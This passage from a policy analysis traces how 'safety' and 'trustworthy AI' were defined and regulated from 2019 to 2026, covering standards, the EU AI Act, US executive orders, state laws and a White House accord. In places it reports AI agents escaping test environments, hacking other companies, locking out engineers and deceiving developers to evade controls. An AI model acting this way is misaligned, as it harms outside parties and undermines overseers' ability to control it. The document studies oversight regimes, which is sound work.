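Researchers' opinions suggest the same. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of people who work on machine learning, 68% wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The 2021 survey treated trustworthiness as part of safety, which it described as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy", and better at following the operator's intentions. Its organisers warn that the surveys' different definitions may explain some of the increase.

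The complaint that the umbrella term diverted funds is plausible but unproven, because none of these studies measures funding. The most relevant evidence is still NIST's 2022 report to Congress, which listed no safety research but covered only the agency's most notable work. Proving the complaint would require a comparison, for example between two similar funding agencies, only one of which organised its grants around trustworthiness after 2019.

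### The complaint from the other side

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that AI safety became too narrow in a different way, because public debate has come to identify it with existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. They think this shuts out researchers who work on safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes people who doubt the existential risk resist safety measures in general. They accept that existential risk deserves study but want to treat AI safety as a continuation of the safety work that engineers do on aircraft and medicines.

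The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini go further in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), arguing that any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems should count as AI safety. Work on bias, misinformation and privacy would then belong to the field as much as work on loss of control. Like Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, they oppose defining AI safety by future catastrophes, but they also oppose treating it as a branch of safety engineering, which is roughly what those two recommend.

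These critics and the critics of the list could both be right. Existential risk may have dominated public debate about AI safety while policy documents used "safety" mainly for product hazards. A focus on existential risk would then do little for a person harmed by a biased lending program, while someone worried about uncontrollable agents would get little help from rules about product hazards.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would make privacy, security and fairness, which NIST lists alongside safety, parts of safety, since each concerns a kind of harm. Explainability would be a means of preventing harm. This would end the rivalry between "safety" and "fairness" as labels, but somebody would still have to divide the budget. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge each effort on its merits. That could favour work on catastrophic risks if those risks are likely enough and the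 work is useful, or work on biased lending if it would do more good for the same money.

A broad definition also makes progress harder to check. A company could spend its whole safety budget on correcting bias in a hiring program and truthfully report that it invests heavily in AI safety, even if it had done nothing to keep its AI agents under control. NIST's list has separate entries for fairness and safety, so a customer or regulator who asked for evidence on each would notice that the company had none for safety.

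## Whether standards turned safety into requirements that can be checked

A regulator who asks for evidence of safety has to know what would count as evidence. The best defence of the 2019 framing is that, once safety was on an official list, standards committees could turn it into a requirement officials can check. Such a requirement needs an agreed definition, a measurable property, a test method, a pass mark, someone to do the checking, and a consequence for failing.

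The guarded blade in the IEC's example has all of these. AI systems had only some of them by December 2026:

| Step | Guarded blade | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition | Freedom from unacceptable risk of injury | Several definitions, which differ on property and rights |
| Measurable property | Time the blade takes to stop | Available for some faults, not for a wrong objective |
| Test method | Lift the cover and time the blade | General standards on AI testing unfinished |
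| Pass mark | One second | Left to each provider in the European draft |
| Someone who checks | The maker or an inspector | Mostly the provider, with outside auditors for management systems |
| Consequence | No legal sale | Fines and withdrawal in the EU, mostly from December 2027 |

In its 2019 plan, NIST called the ability to measure the trustworthiness of AI systems "limited" but gave an example of how to improve it. NIST had developed tests of what emergency response robots can do. The standards organisation ASTM was turning these tests into standards, and buyers used the results to compare robot models. NIST noted that such work covered only particular domains.

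### What the international committee has produced

In 2019, SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, had no project with "safety" in the title. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), Portail Qualité's data sheet on Luxembourg's work on standards.

The committee's overview of trustworthiness, ISO/IEC TR 24028, came out in 2020. It defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, and surveys threats to AI systems and methods for reducing them. But as a technical report, it provides information and sets no requirements, and it does not specify levels of trustworthiness. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on whose expectations count. A hospital manager may expect a triage program to shorten queues, while patients expect it to recognise a stroke.

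SC 42 has made more progress on properties that can be defined mathematically. Its ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. One simple robustness property is stability. A classifier *f* is stable around an input *x*, within a distance ε, if *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε. Software can prove this for some networks. However, someone still has to choose ε, and a classifier can be stable but wrong, like a triage program that ranks every stroke patient last.

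ISO/IEC TR 5469, from January 2024, is about functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system doing its job. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and check the system under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties they need and methods for achieving them.
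- **Class III:** nobody has identified properties and methods that would reduce the risk enough.

A short decision tree that reads the sensor on the blade's cover would probably belong in Class I, because an engineer can check every branch. A neural network that watches for hands near the blade might belong in Class II. A company whose system falls in Class III at least knows that existing methods can't support a claim of safety.

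The report also describes how a conventional safety function can protect people from AI-controlled equipment. For example, a delivery robot could have a bumper switch that cuts power to the motor regardless of the neural network's output, and an inspector could test the switch without understanding the network. This is probably the most reliable way to make an AI product's safety checkable, but somebody has to identify the dangerous event in advance. A bumper switch would not detect, for example, that elderly residents had stopped walking to the shops because of how the robot drives.

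TR 5469 sets no requirements either. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, can set them because it is a technical specification, but it was still in development in July 2026. SC 42's series on testing AI and its guidance on conformity assessment schemes were also still in development then.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, does set requirements. Published in December 2023, it covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. The organisation must assess risks, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside auditor can certify the organisation, and ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the auditors.

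The certificate shows that the organisation had a conforming management system at the time of the audit, not that any particular AI system is safe. Suppose one supplier of triage programs tolerates one missed emergency in 10,000 patients and another tolerates one in 100. Both could earn the certificate if they justify their limits, test against them and act on failures. A hospital that compared only certificates would not see the difference. It could still expect both suppliers to keep records of their risks, because a supplier without them should fail the audit.

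The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for satisfying the quality management article of the EU's AI Act. It found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management systems. The Commission probably meant that an organisation using ISO/IEC 42001 may consider risks to itself, such as lawsuits or lost customers, while the AI Act is about risks to other people.

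### How the AI Act relies on standards

The AI Act is legally binding, unlike most of these documents. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. An inspector can't measure "appropriate", so the EU uses a method it has applied to product laws since 1985, in which legislators write the essential requirements and private standards bodies supply the technical detail.

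The Commission asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them. The Commission then reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, if a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) follows the standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. A provider may ignore the standard, but then has to show compliance another way.

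The five parts of one group of drafts, titled "AI trustworthiness framework", cover logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. None of these covers safety, which is in a separate draft on risk management, along with health and fundamental rights. The European standards therefore treat safety as a goal of the whole set, and most of the other attributes as ways to achieve it. This is closer to the 2016 American research plan, which made transparency and trust parts of safety work, than to NIST's list.

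The Commission had not asked for standards on general-purpose AI models by October 2026, and referred their makers to a code of practice instead.

### Missed deadlines and the Digital Omnibus

CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a revised one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced "exceptional" measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. At a meeting in Copenhagen that November, the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

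The EU then postponed the duties for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the AI Act. The European Parliament adopted its position on June 16, 2026, and governments approved the text on June 29 (Council of the EU, 2026). The amendment entered into force on July 27 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), six days before many of the duties would have begun. Duties for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

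The amendment's preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) attributes the heavier-than-expected compliance burden to delayed standards and to countries being late in setting up their authorities and systems for conformity assessment. The delay is strong evidence that Europe could not yet administer its safety requirements as planned, but the standards were only part of the problem.

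In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the amendment's changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gained time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little could also object to the delay, because people will use these systems for up to 16 more months before the duties apply.

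By late October 2026 the Official Journal had cited one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, which CEN and CENELEC published in July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything". It gives providers a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. According to Digital Policy Alert, providers could use it for the presumption of conformity from October 14. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it mainly covers how a company works, although its purpose is compliance with the Act.

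The trustworthiness framework was much further behind:

| Part | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Submitted for comment in May 2026, publication forecast for May 2027 |
| 2 | Transparency | German edition of the draft listed for January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | In development |
| 4 | Accuracy | Project began in August 2026 |
| 5 | Robustness | Project began in August 2026 |

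The parts on accuracy and robustness, which are the most likely to contain tests of how a system performs, were the last to start. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, gives August 4 as the start date for both. DIN still calls Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness", although its summary of that part describes transparency. The committee therefore seems to have moved accuracy and robustness into new parts, and the drafters may have earlier work to build on.

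Even so, the timetable is very tight. The logging part is forecast to take a year from the start of public comment to publication, and EN 18286 took roughly three more months to be cited. At that pace, drafts on accuracy and robustness would have had to go out for comment by September 2026, a month after the projects began, to be usable in December 2027. They are more likely to be ready for the product rules in August 2028.

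### What the European drafts require

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from May, is the document that deals with safety most directly. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives November 11 as the end of public comment in Germany, so the draft was still open to change late in the year.

Suppose a company follows the draft for a triage program. It identifies hazards, such as ranking a stroke patient as non-urgent because the patient can't describe the symptoms. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, reduces the risk, tests the program, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company has to set objective criteria for that decision, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two companies with very different limits for missed emergencies could therefore both follow the draft if they could justify their criteria.

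ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, also lets the manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable. No single number would suit both a triage program and a hiring program. But makers of medical devices have decades of clinical evidence and more specific standards to help them choose. A company with a new kind of AI system may have neither, so its criteria will be harder to challenge.

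The draft defines harm as injury or damage to health, or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts only if it can lead to one of these, so the definition is narrower than NIST's on such damage but much broader on rights. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft on logging, states that interference with rights can be psychological, societal or economic, and that it counts even if the people affected are unaware of it. If a triage program ranks older patients lower because of their age, a provider has to treat this as harm even if no patient finds out.

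The agent that cancels engineers' access to keep a website online would probably fall outside the definition, because locking out the staff doesn't injure anyone or interfere with any obvious right. It could fall within the definition if the website were part of critical infrastructure.

The definitions also offer a partial test for a misspecified objective. A system's "performance" is its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which includes what the provider says in instructions and sales materials. Suppose a company advertises a triage program that finds the sickest patients, but trains it to predict the cost of treatment. The program will rank cheap but urgent cases too low. An assessor can compare the ranking with the advertisement and doesn't have to guess what the company wanted. NIST's framework also refers to a system's intended purpose, but contains no instruction to look for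 it in the company's advertising.

The test depends on someone noticing the difference, and the draft doesn't require providers to use the newest methods for finding it. Providers must consider the "state of the art", which, according to a note, doesn't necessarily include research still at an experimental stage. That is reasonable for a legal requirement, but it means new techniques for discovering what goal a system has learned may stay outside the standard until engineers generally accept them.

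The draft on logging has requirements that are easier to check. For example, if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider has to keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. An auditor can compare how long a triage company keeps its logs with how long misdiagnoses take to emerge. The draft also allows for risks that the provider didn't identify before putting the system on the market. If such a risk causes an accident, the logs could help investigators prevent another.

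The Commission's reviewers check each standard against a list of criteria. The standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should cover a product's properties, not its maker's competence or resources. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems was the level of detail in the technical requirements. The risk management draft will be a difficult case because its safety criteria depend on choices that each provider makes.

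### Who checks, and what failure costs

Under the AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems on the Act's list assess their own compliance. Products such as many medical devices must be assessed by an outside body, as they were before the Act. National authorities can investigate a system after it is on sale, order the provider to correct or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. They can use these powers for breaches of the high-risk duties only once those duties apply.

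In the United States, where the AI RMF is voluntary, two states gave it legal weight mainly by making it part of a defence. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, as signed in May 2024, covers AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Companies must take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Those that use such systems also need a risk management programme, which is assessed against the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. If the attorney general sues, a company has a defence if it found and cured the violation itself and otherwise complies with one of these frameworks. In August 2025, before the law had applied to anybody, legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed its start to June 30, 2026, so the 2024 text offers little evidence of what happens when a state uses a framework this way.

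The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Among other things, it bans developing or deploying AI to encourage people to harm themselves or others. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

Neither law does much for safety in the sense of preventing accidents. The Colorado law concerns discrimination, which NIST lists under fairness. The Texas ban depends on intent, and accidents are unintended. Courts may also struggle to decide whether a company complies with a framework that NIST says is not a checklist and that lets organisations set their own risk tolerance.

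Both laws refer to the latest version of NIST's text, so the White House can change what counts as a defence in Texas without a vote in the Texas legislature if it orders NIST to revise the framework or the profile.

### Practice and capacity

The evidence on whether companies changed their behaviour is thin. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI about how companies, especially small ones, were coping with the upcoming standards. The organisations included the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The paper dates from March 2025, more than a year before the first standard for the Act, so it can't show whether compliance made any system safer.

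A better study would compare accidents or test results before and after companies adopted a standard, and include similar companies that did not adopt one. Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones would not be enough, because careful companies are probably more likely to seek a certificate.

Governments' capacity also limits how much they can check. Nearly all the agencies that NIST surveyed for its 2022 report to Congress considered AI relevant to their work. Their shared needs included conformity assessment and common contract language for buying AI. Several agencies said their needs were too diverse to coordinate easily. The survey came before the rapid growth in the use of generative AI, so it describes where agencies started rather than their capacity in 2026.

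The Commission's team is small for the task. Seven officials were registered as observers on the European committee, and about a dozen took part in the 2025 review. The team has technical support from the Commission's research centre. The Commission says the review confirmed that it has the expertise to judge the final standards itself, without the outside consultants it has used for other laws.

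### Who writes the standards

If companies write the standards, they may write lenient ones. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the European committee. The European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry, said the group also objected that the public can't see who the committee's members represent or read its minutes.

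The Commission replied that it is reasonable for companies to take an active part, because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. A body representing small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and a trade union confederation leads the work on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

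This reply shows that people from outside industry also take part, but the questionnaire is weak evidence about influence. "Independents" could include consultants, and Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to disclose their clients. The Commission holds no official statistics on experts' affiliations, so outsiders can't verify the result. Attendance also costs money. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000 for their work on all kinds of standards. The Commission concedes that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

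The effort to speed up the work may have made this worse. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the smaller drafting group and shorter procedure could undermine consensus. Choosing experts who were already active also favours organisations that could afford to take part.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on November 25, 2026, without finding maladministration. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards and is working to involve civil society more. She also suggested ways to make the standards bodies more transparent.

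More transparency would help outsiders judge who shaped the definitions and tests. It would do less to prevent lenient limits for passing those tests, because if a standard lets each company choose its own limits, companies can set lenient ones without dominating the committee.

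## Frontier AI rules that treat safety on its own, 2023 to 2026

While European committees drafted standards for products such as hiring tools, governments wrote separate rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They start from a few severe harms, such as a biological weapon or a model that its developer can't control, and set out what developers should do to prevent them. Fairness, explainability and most of the other attributes of trustworthy AI play little part in these rules.

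### Three texts in three days

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on October 30, 2023, two days before Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit. The order has "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in its title and repeats the phrase several times, but its structure gives priority to safety and security. The first of its eight principles is that AI must be "safe and secure", and the first part with instructions for agencies covers the safety and security of AI technology. Equity, consumer protection and privacy have their own principles further down. Trustworthiness has no principle of its own, and the order's definitions don't include "trustworthy".

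The order also created a category of AI defined by the harm it could do, the "dual-use foundation model". This is a large model, trained on broad data, that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards. Evasion of human control is close to what AI safety researchers worry about, and the 2019 documents had no equivalent.

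Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and what they found in red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. Until NIST wrote guidance, the reports had to include any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, hack or replicate itself. The reporting was legally required under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, whereas NIST's risk framework was voluntary.

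Officials also had to decide which models to cover before anyone had tested them. As a stopgap, the order applied the duty to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in 10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. An inspector can check the amount of training computation from computing records, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, so an efficiently trained model could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold.

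The G7 countries published their Hiroshima code of conduct on the same day. It sets out eleven voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, and its stated aim is to promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI worldwide". It builds explicitly on the OECD Principles but is more specific about severe risks. Under the code, developers should consider, for example, whether a model could help someone make weapons or could copy itself. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting system in which companies give their own accounts of how they follow the code.

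Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration at the British summit, held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional, and named problems of control and of alignment with human intent. The declaration also calls for AI to be trustworthy, but in a general passage near the start.

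American officials continued to group safety, security and trustworthiness together for another year. The title of Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security ends with "the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence", according to *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

### Safety institutes lose the word "safety"

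Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit. The British one grew out of a government taskforce on frontier AI, and the American one was part of NIST. Neither was a regulator, so developers gave them access to models voluntarily. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before and after release. That November the two institutes published the results of joint tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software development, and how well the model's safeguards resisted attempts to bypass them. Tests like these measure particular abilities and weaknesses, not whether a model is trustworthy.

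The American and British governments both moved away from the word "safety" in 2025. In February they declined to sign a statement at the Paris AI summit that called for, among other things, AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy". Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Three days later, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The British government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

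In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the US AI Safety Institute's outside partners. In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation.

The institutes' work changed less than their names. The British institute, though now named for security, continued its safety research on how to align and control AI systems, and in July 2025 it launched a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research. CAISI still arranged voluntary tests with developers, with an emphasis on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It also began evaluating foreign models, and in September 2025 it reported that agents built on the most secure model it tested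 from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models.

In 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. Microsoft signed a broader parallel agreement with the British institute. The agreements show that the institutes still had access to models, but not what the institutes found or whether any developer changed anything as a result.

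The clearest loss was the connection between safety and fairness. Both governments dropped bias from the institutes' work at about the same time as they dropped "safety" from the names, which suggests that officials had come to associate "safety" with political disputes over content. The term "trustworthy AI" may have contributed to that association, because official lists had grouped safety with fairness for years.

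### The EU's Safety and Security chapter

The EU separated safety from the other attributes most formally. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Companies can sign that chapter alone, as xAI did. Meta refused to sign any of the code.

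Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code also lists misalignment with human intent among the model tendencies that can create risk. A signatory therefore has to look for something close to a misspecified objective as part of its safety work, whereas NIST's framework covers this mostly under headings other than safety.

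The duty to decide whether a risk is acceptable shows how much more detailed the code is than OECD principle 1.4, which asks that AI systems not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". Under the code, a company goes through several steps:

1. It defines measurable tiers for each risk, mainly in terms of what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
2. It adds a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and safeguards can fail.
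3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explains the decision in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for such models.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, it does not go ahead with development or release until it has reduced the risk.

Suppose a company sets a tier for biological weapons at an uplift of 25 percentage points, with a margin of 5 points. In a trial on harmless parts of the work, volunteers with a search engine complete 30% of the steps and volunteers with the model complete 52%. The uplift of 22 points is below the tier, but adding the margin brings it to 27, so the company has to treat the model as having reached the tier and add safeguards before release. Under the OECD's principle, the company could argue that 22 points is a reasonable risk, and critics would have no figure to hold it to.

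But the company itself chose the 25 points. The European draft on risk management leaves the same choice to makers of triage programs, but under the code the AI Office receives the company's reasoning and can challenge it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still meet the legal duties behind it and show compliance another way.

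The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The OECD's principle does not require any reporting.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

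Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Even if nobody is hurt, they must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. AI safety advocates did not get a legal duty like this from NIST in 2019.

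The definition also has a large gap. A developer probably has nothing to report under this law if its agent escapes a test environment and breaks into another company's computers, as several agents did in 2026, but injures nobody and doesn't deceive the developer.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026 that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Without audits, the public has to trust a company's own account of whether it follows its framework. An auditor can check that account, but a company that promises little in its framework can pass easily.

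These laws survived a federal attempt to discourage state regulation. In *Executive Order 14365*, of December 11, 2025, President Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify laws that may compel developers to disclose or report information in violation of the Constitution. Opponents could use that argument against requirements to publish frameworks and report incidents. The order never mentions trustworthy AI, and it uses "safety" only in "child safety protections", a subject on which states could keep their own laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois followed in July 2026.

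### Early access for the government

By the following spring, the White House was also considering more oversight of AI. Trump abruptly postponed a draft order in late May, then signed a nearly identical one, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), on June 2, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are therefore counted back from the release to those partners, who may get a model well before the public does.

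The order is about cybersecurity. Agencies had to create a classified process for measuring a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST is only one of the bodies the agencies consult. The test leaves out help with biological weapons, which Biden's order covered, and evasion of human control. The order also rules out any mandatory licence for new models.

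The order does not use the words "safe", "safety" or "trustworthy". The only related term is "trusted partners", which describes people and organisations, not AI. The order promises the "best and most secure technology", but the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, changes this to the "best and safest tech". The administration evidently still thought that safety appealed to the public.

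In September, a coalition of advocacy groups objected to the secrecy of the process. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework made under the order and to develop it openly, which would be consistent with the OECD's transparency principle. Officials have good reasons to keep some test questions secret, because developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. But outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is sensible without knowing what it is.

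### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
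- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** independently assesses the controls.
- **A committee of independent directors** receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the response.

The first layer brings alignment into a White House safety agreement and applies it to training as well as finished products. It responds to cases, disclosed by three of the signatories, in which models reached beyond their test environments. The other layers could help when a company's staff disagree about risk. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about cybersecurity months before one of its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A board committee would be harder to keep uninformed if it heard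 directly from auditors.

However, the accord has no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. He also told reporters it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models", which seems inconsistent with a promise to hire outside auditors. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, so the agreement may change little at the most careful ones.

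On December 3 the White House published dates for the commitments. By December 31, 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also have little to audit at first, because the minimum standards are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Because the standards are internal, they could differ between companies.

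In September the companies agreed to stop models from entering technical systems in "unintended" ways. The December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, also changed that word to "unexpected". The difference could matter if a company expects its agents to probe outside networks but never intended them to. The change may be accidental, but an auditor would need to know which word applies.

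### Which terms survived

The signatories wrote that every company should develop AI safely and in a manner that "builds trust with customers and the public". The passages of the accord that Mascellino, Deutscher and Duball quote do not use the word "trustworthy". They keep the older argument about adoption, since the companies want the public's trust, but omit the list of attributes that was supposed to earn it.

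| Text | Main terms | "Trustworthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Safe, secure | In the title and repeated |
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Safe, secure | In the stated aim |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Safe, catastrophic harm, alignment | In a general passage |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Safety, security, systemic risk | In the stated aim |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Child safety | Absent |
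| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Secure, trusted partners | Absent |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Safely, alignment, builds trust | Not in the quoted passages |

The word "trustworthy" still appears in the European code because the code repeats the AI Act's aim of promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI. It has no practical role in the safety chapter, where a company could follow every step without asking whether its model is trustworthy.

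The term "superintelligence" makes the American texts of late 2026 easy to misread. Researchers usually use it for a hypothetical intellect that far exceeds human abilities, but in the accord it means AI, as *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Somebody who sees only the accord's title could conclude that the companies made promises about a distant technology, but the promises cover models they already sell. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). That period ended on November 28, and some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

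### Did the umbrella fail, or did it prepare the way?

One reading of these rules is that trustworthy AI failed as a way to handle severe risks. Governments that already had NIST's framework and the OECD Principles still decided they needed new categories, institutions and deadlines. The new rules address whether a model can help make a weapon or escape control, which a list of good qualities doesn't address directly. When the White House began to consider oversight in May 2026, the Future of Life Institute called it a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). In 2019 the same institute belonged to the joint group that helped NIST write its plan for voluntary standards.

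The term didn't cause all the problems attributed to it in this reading. Models in 2019 could not plan a cyberattack, so a standard written then would have had little to test. Voluntary compliance caused most of the failure, and the accord is also voluntary, although it names alignment explicitly and has no list of attributes.

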